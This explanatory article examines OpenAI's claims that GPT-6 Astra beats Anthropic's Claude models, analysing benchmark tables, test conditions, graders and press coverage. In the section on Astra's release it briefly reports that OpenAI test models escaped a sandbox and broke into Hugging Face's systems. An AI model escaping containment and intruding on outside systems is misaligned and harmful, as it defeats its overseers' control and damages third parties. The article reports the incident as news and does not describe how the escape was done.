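# OpenAI's claims that GPT-6 Astra beats Anthropic's models: the September 2026 launch comparisons and the conditions behind them

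## The launch and what OpenAI claimed about Anthropic's models

GPT-6 Astra is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and other data that can write, reason, code and operate other software. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, released it on 3 September 2026. Former senior OpenAI staff had founded the company's closest rival, Anthropic, about five years earlier. Anthropic sells its models under the name Claude. OpenAI's launch post described Astra as the best model in the world and listed its test scores beside those of three Claude models. Some of the press then reported, without qualification, that OpenAI had moved ahead of Anthropic. How accurate that is depends on what OpenAI claimed, which models it compared and how it ran the tests.

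### The models and their prices

Anthropic's newest model at the time was Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier. It was the company's leading generally available model and the successor to Claude Fable 5, released in June. Claude Mythos is Fable with fewer safeguards (the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous work), and Anthropic offers it only to a restricted group of users. OpenAI's comparison also has separate columns for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own previous leading model. On one test, Opus 5 also answers the questions that Fable 5.1 refuses.

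Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list price for developers who call them from their own software, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, put Astra's price at roughly 2.5 times the promotional price of Sol.

Two models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to use. At these rates, a task costs $2 if a model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000, but $1.50 if it writes only 10,000. OpenAI claimed a lower estimated cost per task for Astra in several categories. This may explain why SentiSense, a stock-market analysis site, titled its launch-day note *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* even though the token prices are equal. SentiSense pointed out that with prices level, Astra "has to win on measured cost per finished task".

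### How Astra came out

The release came later than OpenAI wanted. In July the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI then slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, after determining that the model's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on what precautions a model needs. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) dates the slowdown to August.

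In launch week, OpenAI first announced that Astra was coming and that only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. Its president, Greg Brockman, and several researchers then briefed reporters. Fortune and VentureBeat place the briefing on Thursday 3 September, the day of the release, while one article in The Next Web says Wednesday. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the same week.

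On the first day, only a limited group of organisations could use Astra, including members of Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get access "in the coming days". So almost nobody outside OpenAI could check the comparisons when they appeared. One exception was the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and had tried the model beforehand.

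### What a score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or broken programs to repair, with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score depends on the tasks chosen and how the test is run as well as on the model, though developers quote scores as if they were properties of the model alone.

The harness, the software around a model during a test, can affect how well the model performs. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, a report for Fortune, Forlini (2026) described it as basically a set of tools that help the model complete the task. It also controls how many steps the model may take, what it can remember from one step to the next, and what happens when a conversation grows too long for the model to hold at once.

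The footnotes to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, include a small example of how test limits can change a model's score. OpenAI built a test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked models to turn each flaw into a working attack. Sol scored 5.5% with a maximum of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. OpenAI put the 5.5% in its table next to Astra's 39.0% and gave the higher figure in the footnote. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one, though Astra might also score higher with looser limits.

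Reasoning effort also affects scores. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the effort setting, which runs from none to max, controls how much of this they do. More effort usually produces better answers but takes longer and costs more. Each cell in OpenAI's tables gives a model's highest score at any effort setting, but not which setting produced it or how much it cost.

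Then there are refusals. A model refuses when it declines a request that its training or its developer's filters mark as dangerous. The version of Astra on sale, for example, refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations of an attack. When a model refuses benchmark questions, the tester has to choose what to do:

- count each refusal as a wrong answer;
- leave the model out of the test;
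- test a version with fewer safeguards;
- send the refused question to another model and score that model's answer, which is called a fallback.

The choice can change the score a good deal, and OpenAI handled it differently across tests. It left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because, it wrote, they refuse most of the questions. On a test of hacking skill and another of reading computer screens, it put Mythos scores in the Fable columns. On a health benchmark, it let Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 is partly based on Opus 5's answers.

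### What OpenAI wrote

The claims in the launch post range from very general to very exact, and they commit OpenAI to different things.

OpenAI's most general claims were superlatives. It introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what its developer and users intend and keeps within the limits they set. It also called Astra "the world's best computer use model" and "the best model for software engineering to date". None of these phrases comes with a measure. They cover every rival, so "most intelligent" implies "more intelligent than any Claude model", but a reader who wants to test that claim must first decide what counts as intelligence.

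The post also changes its wording on alignment. It first describes Astra as "the world's most aligned", which includes a comparison with Anthropic's models, but later passages use "our most aligned model", which compares Astra only with OpenAI's own. Sam Altman, the chief executive, kept to the narrower claim after the launch. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* quotes him calling Astra the company's "most aligned model ever".

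OpenAI also made more specific claims about individual fields. It called Astra "state-of-the-art", meaning that it has the best results known, in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It added that Astra had set new records in mathematics and science, and that it caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model OpenAI had tested. These claims are easier to check than the superlatives, but "state-of-the-art" is still imprecise. In software engineering, for example, it could mean leading on every coding benchmark, on most of them, or on the ones the model's maker considers important. OpenAI did not specify which it meant, so it is unclear how many benchmarks Astra would have to lose for the claim to be false.

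OpenAI also wrote that Astra "saturates" three benchmarks, meaning that it scores too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. OpenAI reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known software flaws. These scores are weaker evidence that Astra beats Anthropic's best model, Fable 5.1, than they appear, because OpenAI published a Fable 5.1 score only for FrontierMath. On the other two benchmarks, Opus 5 is the only Claude model with a published score.

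The exact claims are in nine tables near the end of the post, with columns for Astra, Sol, the three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tables explicitly compare Astra with Anthropic's models, and anyone with access to the models and the tests can try to repeat the comparisons. For example, Astra scored 64.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done through a computer's command line. Other results in the tables are hard to reconcile with the post's superlatives. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one general score, OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Astra at 61.2.

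The post names Claude models only in its tables and footnotes. Its running text mentions Anthropic once, in a remark about the programming interfaces used in a safety test. When OpenAI described in the text how much better Astra is, it nearly always compared it with Sol. The customers it quoted praising Astra also compared it with Sol, or with unnamed "other models". OpenAI edited the post after publication, but the launch-day copy opens with the same superlatives and the same list of six fields as the 5 September copy.

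### How others put it

The stronger wording came from the press, most boldly in The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The article reported OpenAI as saying that Astra outperforms every rival, "including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini", and then quoted the sentence about the six fields, which names neither company. The word "overtaken" is not in the launch post, and no OpenAI executive used it or mentioned Anthropic in the remarks that Fortune, Axios, Fox Business and The Next Web quoted. It appears to be the site's own summary.

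Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) similarly reports, again without a quotation, that OpenAI said Astra surpasses Anthropic's most advanced models. This is a fair enough reading of "the world's most intelligent" model, since the most intelligent model must surpass the rest. But it credits OpenAI with a direct statement about Anthropic, when the company's boast was about the whole field. "Overtaken Anthropic" goes further. It turns a claim about a model into one about a company, and it implies that OpenAI had been behind, which OpenAI did not write.

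Other outlets followed the tables more closely. The Free Press Journal wrote that OpenAI had published comparisons putting Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 "on several fronts", and also reported that Fable 5.1 led on the broader intelligence index. Forlini wrote that OpenAI's assessments showed Astra beating Fable 5.1 "on a wide range of tasks". She then cited two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, but OpenAI had published no Fable 5.1 score for either. The Anthropic figure she gave was Opus 5's 30% on ARC-AGI-3. The next day Fortune added a clarification about the conditions of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 test.

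OpenAI's executives also made claims about Astra that don't help a buyer choose between it and Claude. Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Aidan Clark, who leads research on training, said that the jump from Sol to Astra was larger than the jump that had led to Sol, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) in VentureBeat.

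### The commercial setting

OpenAI had a financial interest in the comparison. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times described the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic and put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion ahead of a planned public offering. Semafor also described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. The Next Web added that cheaper Chinese models were already affecting the debate over both companies' valuations, and called Brockman's statement about AGI a declaration by an interested party "at a moment when the declaration is worth money".

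The same caution applies to the word "best" in a launch post, and to the choice of which rivals' scores to print beside one's own. Readers have reason to check the test conditions closely, but not to assume that the scores are wrong. Leading on benchmarks also did not settle the commercial contest between the two companies. Parekh (2026), in the *AI* newsletter of 26 November, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and valued each company at around $1.2 trillion.

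The launch coverage in Fortune, Axios, Semafor, Fox Business, The Next Web and The Free Press Journal contains no response from Anthropic to OpenAI's figures.

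## OpenAI's published scores, row by row

The copy of OpenAI's launch post stored on 5 September has nine tables with 40 rows in total. Astra has a score in all 40, Sol in 38, and Fable 5.1 in 17.

Astra beat Fable 5.1 in 15 of those 17 rows. Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a set of expert-level questions that a model may research on the web. It also beat Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by 65.7 to 61.2. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also beat Astra on both benchmarks.

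But an older Claude model scored higher than Fable 5.1 in six of the 17 rows. Ten further rows have a score for Fable 5 or Opus 5 but none for Fable 5.1. Compared with the highest Claude score in each of these 27 rows, Astra is ahead in 21, level in one and behind in five.

This second count is slightly unfair to Astra because it compares one model with up to three, and the highest of three scores is more likely to be partly due to luck. But Anthropic's customers can use all three models, and OpenAI's superlatives cover all of them.

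The 27 rows below are ordered by Astra's lead over the best Claude score. The figures are percentages, except for the two Artificial Analysis indices.

| Benchmark | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Best Claude score | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | 88.0 | – | 12.5 (Opus 5) | +75.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 | – | 30.2 (Opus 5) | +69.7 |
| ExploitBench | 100.0 | – | 70 (Opus 5) | +30 |
| Internal Design Tasks | 50.0 | – | 35.8 (Fable 5) | +14.2 |
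| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6 | 52.6 | 52.6 (Fable 5.1) | +12.0 |
| ExploitGym | 42.4 | 30.4 | 30.4 (Fable 5.1) | +12.0 |
| BenchCAD | 95.9 | 84.3 | 84.3 (Fable 5.1) | +11.6 |
| AutomationBench | 41.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 (Fable 5.1) | +10.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 (Fable 5.1, Fable 5) | +9.8 |
| Internal computer use safety (lower is better) | 2.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 (Fable 5.1) | +7.1 |
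| Internal Data Science Tasks | 40.9 | – | 34.7 (Fable 5) | +6.2 |
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | 63.9 | 57.8 | 57.8 (Fable 5.1) | +6.1 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7 | – | 87.3 (Fable 5) | +5.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 90.4 (Opus 5) | +4.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3 | – | 55.5 (Opus 5) | +3.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4 | 58.1 | 60.9 (Fable 5) | +2.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6 | – | 70.2 (Opus 5) | +2.4 |
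| GPQA Diamond | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 (Fable 5.1, Opus 5) | +2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 55.8 (Fable 5.1) | +2.1 |
| BrowseComp | 91.5 | – | 90.8 (Opus 5) | +0.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.7 (Opus 5) | +0.4 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 (Fable 5) | 0 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.5 (Fable 5) | −0.2 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 63.6 | 64.9 (Fable 5) | −0.4 |
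| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | – | 68.1 (Opus 5) | −1.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) | −4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | 65.0 | 65.0 (Fable 5.1) | −7.8 |

A count of wins gives a lead of 0.4 points the same weight as a lead of 12, and ten of the 27 gaps are smaller than three points. Some rows also overlap, since FrontierCode Extended contains all the tasks in FrontierCode Main, and the Coding Agent Index draws on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE, which have their own rows.

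### Where Astra is well ahead

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, puts a model in a simulated company and gives it an office task to finish alone. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the model has to mark a deal as won and notify the right team. Three deals have nearly identical names, the spreadsheets contain out-of-date exchange rates, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email that the model has to find. A program then checks the records and the outbox, and the model fails the whole task if it sent even one message to the wrong team.

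Astra finished 41.4% of these tasks and Fable 5.1 finished 31.4%. But in 260 of the 657 tasks, according to Zapier, Opus 5 took over steps that Fable 5.1's safety filter refused. Opus 5 alone scored 26.9%. The ten-point gap is therefore a reasonable guide to what a customer would get from each company, but it measures Fable 5.1's own ability less well.

Terminal-Bench Science has 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own research, and hidden tests check the files the model produces. OpenAI listed Astra 12 points ahead of Fable 5.1, using the 52.6% that Anthropic had published for Fable 5.1. The lead may be wider, since the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* has Astra at 68.1% and Fable 5.1 at 40%.

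In BenchCAD, a model writes code to reproduce a machine part from pictures of it, and the score measures how closely the resulting shape overlaps the original. In ExploitGym, a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scores about 12 points higher than the best Claude model on each, although the Claude score on ExploitGym comes from Mythos.

The three largest leads in the tables are less informative, because Opus 5 is the only Claude model with a score:

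- SRE-Bench asks a model to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Opus 5 scored 12.5%, and OpenAI didn't report how many of the tasks it refused.
- ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra a score of 62.7% in a different test setup.
- On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The 30-point gap therefore overstates Astra's lead over Anthropic's strongest model.

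### How much of a gap could be luck

A different set of equally hard tasks would give a somewhat different benchmark score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). If two models' scores have standard errors a and b, the standard error of the gap between them is √(a² + b²). By the usual rule of thumb, a gap of less than two standard errors is weak evidence that one model is better.

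FrontierMath Tier 4 is small enough that OpenAI's percentages can be converted into problem counts. A typical problem in the wider FrontierMath collection takes a specialist several hours, the hardest take days, and Tier 4 is the most difficult part. The tier has 43 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. Two of them are public, and scores normally cover the other 41. OpenAI's scores of 97.6% and 87.8% are consistent with 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41.

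Astra's lead of nearly ten points equals four problems out of 41. The standard error is √(0.878 × 0.122/41), or about five points, for Fable 5.1's score and about two and a half points for Astra's.

Because both models faced the same problems, their results can also be compared problem by problem. If Fable 5.1 also failed the one problem that Astra missed, the models differed on four problems, and Astra solved all four. When two equally good models differ on four problems, one of them will solve all four one time in eight. If Fable 5.1 solved the problem that Astra missed, the split was five to one in Astra's favor, which is even weaker evidence that Astra is better.

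The same arithmetic gives these results for other rows:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Astra's lead over best Claude | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | −7.8 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| AutomationBench | 657 | +10.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | +9.8 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 70 | +12.0 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
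| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | +2.1 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | +0.4 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 100 | −0.2 | 7.1 | under 0.1 |

These estimates assume that both companies ran the full set of tasks. They are also cautious, because testers often average several runs of each task, which reduces noise, and because models tend to find the same tasks hard, which makes the gap between them steadier than either score. On Terminal-Bench Science, Anthropic put the standard error of its own scores at 3.5 to 4.5 points. If Astra's is similar, its lead is about two standard errors instead of one and a half. Snorkel's much larger gap makes it unlikely that this lead is due to chance.

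Astra's 7.8-point loss on Humanity's Last Exam is the most statistically reliable of the seven results. The exam has 2,500 questions, so a gap of that size is far too large to be due to the choice of questions. AutomationBench is the most reliable of Astra's wins.

On DeepSWE, Astra scored 74.1% and Opus 5 scored 73.7%, but another run could easily reverse their order. The benchmark has only 113 programming tasks, which gives each score a standard error of about four points, ten times Astra's lead. Epoch AI notes that each model attempts the full set four times. If all 452 attempts counted, Astra had 335 successes and Opus 5 had 333. When Artificial Analysis (2026) used DeepSWE as part of its coding index, Astra scored 68% and Sol 72%, whereas OpenAI's table has Astra narrowly ahead of Sol.

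Besides sampling error, the choice of grading model can cast doubt on small gaps. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 conversations that doctors wrote, and another AI model grades the answers. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5 scores 60.9%, 2.5 points behind Astra. Anthropic used a different grading model and got 63.3% for Fable 5, almost exactly Astra's score.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and can see part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's earlier article *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI had 28 of the tier's 48 problems, with solutions, and that Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch has since removed seven problems from the tier. Unless the arrangement has changed, OpenAI has at least half of the remaining 41. This access can't explain most of Astra's score, though, because Astra missed only one problem and so must have solved nearly all of the held-back ones too.

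### "The best model for software engineering"

Astra beat Fable 5.1 in all five of the coding table's six rows where both have a score. For a developer choosing between only these two models, this is some support for OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering. Against the best Claude score in each row, however, Astra won three and lost three.

| Coding row | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
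|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | 63.9 | 57.8 | 50.3 | – |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | – | 67.2 | 68.1 |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers difficult engineering work at the command line, such as physics simulations, formal proofs and code for graphics chips. Astra scored 2.1 points higher than Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran each task 15 times for its Fable 5.1 score and put the standard error at 1.6 to 2 points. Even if the standard error is only 1.6 points, the gap could be due to chance.

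Anthropic also reported 60.9% on this test for Mythos 5.1, three points above Astra. OpenAI left that score out, although it used Mythos scores in the Fable columns elsewhere. If it were included, Astra would lose six of the 27 rows instead of five. Few customers can use Mythos 5.1, which is a fair reason to leave it out of a comparison of products, but a weaker one when the claim is about the best model "to date".

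DeepSWE consists of long programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects. Fable 5.1 has the lowest score of the six models in OpenAI's row, so Astra's 6.7-point lead over it is a poor measure of its lead over Anthropic. Anthropic attributed part of the low score to the marking. It said some hidden tests accept only one way of solving an ambiguous task, and that Fable 5.1 failed them with solutions that were as good or more thorough. Epoch AI, however, says the tests check what the software does, not how the programmer built it. Anthropic has an interest in its explanation, but the two accounts are partly compatible, because a test of behaviour can still fail a program for rejecting an input that the reference solution accepts.

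FrontierCode tests whether a fix is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Cognition, which built the test, says in *Introducing FrontierCode* that each task took 40 hours of effort. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading covers tests, style and the project's own conventions, and an attempt that fails any essential requirement scores zero. On the 100 hardest tasks, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5 score within 0.2 points of one another.

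The older Fable 5 beats Fable 5.1 here because the grader counts any change outside the task as a failure, even a helpful one. Anthropic found that when Fable 5.1 thinks for longer, it solves more problems but also makes more small changes that nobody asked for, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. Teams that want minimal fixes may agree with this rule, while others may not mind the extra changes.

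Astra's three coding losses are no stronger as evidence than its two narrow wins. It lost by less than half a point on two overlapping versions of FrontierCode and by 1.1 points on an index. The only coding gap of more than about two points is on Internal Database Migration Tasks, which OpenAI wrote and ran itself. On the public coding tests, OpenAI's own figures put Astra level with the best Claude models and don't establish that it is better.

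The choice of tests matters as well. Two days before Astra's release, Anthropic published scores on three coding benchmarks that are missing from OpenAI's table, and Fable 5.1 was well ahead of Sol on all of them:

- 81.2% to 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses real problems from software projects;
- 0.57 to 0.32 on FrontierSWE, where a single task can take a model close to 20 hours;
- 73.4% to 67.2% on CursorBench, which the coding company Cursor bases on requests from its users.

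A claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering would be easier to believe if the table included these benchmarks. Astra is stronger than Sol and might have won on them too, and Anthropic had its own reasons for choosing them.

### The blank cells

Thirteen of the 40 rows have no Claude score, and ten more have one only for an older Claude model. Fable 5.1 had been on sale for two days, which probably explains some of the gaps. Anthropic noted, for example, that its ARC-AGI-3 results weren't ready when it released the model. The short time can't explain all of the gaps, because OpenAI ran Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional. It also reported Fable 5.1 scores on two of its internal tests, but only Fable 5 scores on its design and data science tasks.

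The missing Fable 5.1 score on the Coding Agent Index matters most for the software engineering claim. OpenAI listed Fable 5 and Opus 5 there, both slightly ahead of Astra. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 62, with Opus 5 at 60. Those scores aren't on the same scale as those in OpenAI's table, where Astra has 67.0 and Opus 5 has 68.1, but they suggest that including Fable 5.1 wouldn't have given Astra another win.

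OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard, has a similar gap. Anthropic had published a score of 77.9% for Fable 5.1, higher than Astra's 72.6%. OpenAI said in a footnote that it used the benchmark's official settings for Claude rather than the modified tasks and grading behind Anthropic's figure. The objection is reasonable, because the change of setup raised Opus 5's score from 70.2% in OpenAI's table to 75.4% in Anthropic's. But on Anthropic's version, Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Opus 5. Adding that difference to OpenAI's Opus 5 score gives 72.7%, about level with Astra. The estimate is rough, since OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection, but it makes the claim of "the world's best computer use model" look much less certain than the row suggests.

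OpenAI claims the state of the art in science, but in biology and chemistry it compared Astra only with Sol. It said it left out Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 because of refusals, but gave no reason for leaving out Anthropic's Opus 5. Astra scored modestly higher than Sol: 37.1% to 32.3% on GeneBench Pro, 49.3% to 47.4% on MedChemBench and 60.3% to 59.9% on LifeSciBench. Anthropic reported much larger leads over Sol for Mythos 5.1 on its own life science tests, including 69.2% to 43.2% in organic chemistry and 49.3% to 35.5% at predicting the effects of protein mutations. Each company chose its own tests, so these results don't show whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 is better.

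Both long-context rows, which test whether a model can find details in very long texts, are also blank for every Claude model, as are five of the six alignment rows. The Dutch version of OpenAI's launch post, in a copy from 10 September, has rows for theoretical computer science and the easier tiers of FrontierMath that the English copy lacks.

### Tests that only OpenAI can run

OpenAI labelled eight of the 40 rows "internal". In the text, it also describes the test built from 20 Chrome flaws as internal, which makes nine. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also built a variant of ExploitGym to see whether a model would attack systems outside its assigned target.

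If a test's tasks are unpublished, the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. AutomationBench and FrontierMath keep most of their tasks secret for this reason, but an outside organisation holds them and can test every company's models on them. With an internal test, OpenAI chooses the tasks, runs its competitors' models and marks the answers. Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks resemble those Astra was trained on, or whether Claude would have scored higher if run differently. For the design, data science and database tests, the post doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate a standard error.

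Four internal rows include a Claude score, and Astra won all four. Without them, Astra still leads overall, with 17 wins, one tie and five losses against the best Claude score, and 13 wins and two losses against Fable 5.1. But in software engineering, removing the internal row leaves Astra with two wins and three losses against the best Claude scores, all by about two points or less.

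## The test conditions in OpenAI's footnotes

Public benchmarks are easier to trust than internal ones because outsiders can run them too, but two companies' scores aren't strictly comparable if they used different tools, instructions or time limits. OpenAI disclosed many such differences in a line below its tables and in the footnotes. Some help Astra, some help Claude, and a few could help either.

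### Where the Claude scores come from

Ten of the 17 scores in OpenAI's Fable 5.1 column match those in Anthropic's system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safety findings. OpenAI can't have lowered those ten scores by running Claude badly, because it printed the scores Anthropic had reported. HealthBench Professional is the only benchmark where both companies give a percentage for Fable 5.1 and the percentages differ.

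| Benchmark | Fable 5.1, OpenAI's table | Fable 5.1, Anthropic's card | Main difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 | Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 in its own coding tool, Claude Code |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 63.6 | 63.6 | Astra had an added instruction |
| BenchCAD | 84.3 | 84.3 | Anthropic changed the test in three ways |
| HealthBench Professional | 58.1 | 62.1 | Each company used its own model as grader |
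| OSWorld 2.0 | – | 77.9 | Anthropic used corrected tasks and grading |

For the older Fable 5, OpenAI sometimes used scores from a public leaderboard instead of Anthropic's own runs. The leaderboard score was higher than Anthropic's on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (44.5% versus 42.0%) and lower on Terminal-Bench Science (21.4% versus 24.7%), so there's no sign that OpenAI picked whichever figure was worse for Claude.

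With borrowed scores, the two models being compared may have been tested under different rules. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions. It also had Opus 5 read every transcript and marked an answer wrong if Fable 5.1 had found it on such a site. OpenAI's footnotes don't mention any precautions for Astra. Precautions like these tend to lower a score, so they can't explain why Fable 5.1 beat Astra on this exam.

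### The highest score at any effort level

OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", which slightly favours a model tested at several settings, because scores vary from run to run and the highest of several is more likely to be a lucky one. If two effort settings are equally good and each score has a random error of two points, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. With five equally good settings, the excess is about 2.3 points. Real settings aren't equally good, so the excess is probably smaller.

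Anthropic normally tested only at maximum effort and averaged five runs. Where OpenAI copied such a score, the comparison gives Astra a slight advantage. FrontierCode is an exception because Anthropic also reported each model's best setting, which was medium effort for Fable 5.1 and the second-highest setting for Fable 5. Luck of about a point could change which model leads in the rows where they are nearly level, but it wouldn't erase Astra's larger leads.

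### Changed tasks and added instructions

A footnote to BenchCAD, the test of rebuilding machine parts from pictures, warns that Claude's scores reflect three modifications. Anthropic describes them as minor:

- It corrected the instructions, which had mixed up the four camera positions.
- It let the grader accept a second, equivalent way of representing a shape.
- It graded the last block of code in an answer instead of the first.

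All three changes are more likely to raise a score than to lower it. If Astra ran without them, its 11.6-point lead may be understated. But the benchmark's maintainers have since adopted the first two changes, and OpenAI may have used the updated version, in which case the effect on the lead is close to zero.

Tools affect BenchCAD scores far more than these modifications do. Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% when it could run code and crop the images, and 43.7% when it couldn't. OpenAI printed the higher figure, which is more favorable to Anthropic, but didn't specify what tools Astra had. Anthropic tested on a random 1,000 of the 17,900 parts, which it has found to give scores within about one point of the full set.

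The condition on FrontierCode favours Astra. OpenAI gave Astra an extra developer message, a standing instruction that the model reads before the task. It included instructions to "avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity" and to follow the project's conventions. Fable 5.1 had lost points on this test for making changes outside the task. Anthropic had tried a similar instruction, which asked for brevity and no unnecessary comments, and found that Fable 5.1 made fewer such changes. However, it published the scores from the unmodified test.

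So Astra had help with a problem that Anthropic had chosen not to fix. Anthropic didn't publish Fable 5.1's score with the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only 0.9 points on the extended version and 2.4 on the harder one, so a modest effect could erase either lead. In OpenAI's defence, it printed the message in full and said it hadn't optimised the wording for the test. It also noted that Codex, its coding product, uses a similar message, so Codex customers would benefit from much the same instruction.

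For OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test, OpenAI used the Claude results that the benchmark's authors had obtained under the official settings instead of Anthropic's higher scores. This is the fairer choice if Astra was also tested on the official tasks. It is unclear which model any remaining bias favors, because Astra might also have scored higher with Anthropic's corrections to the benchmark.

Anthropic left its safety filters on in the test that gave Fable 5.1 its 77.9%, and scored any task in which they intervened as zero, which counted against the model. Both companies' figures are partial scores, which give credit for each completed stage of a task. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in full. OpenAI's table doesn't include this stricter score for Astra.

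### The grader on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional and had GPT-5.4, one of its older models, grade the answers. This is the benchmark's intended procedure. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, and all three of its models scored higher:

| Model | Grader GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's run) | Grader Opus 4.8 (Anthropic's run) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
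| Fable 5 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 2.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 56.4 | 59.8 | 3.4 |

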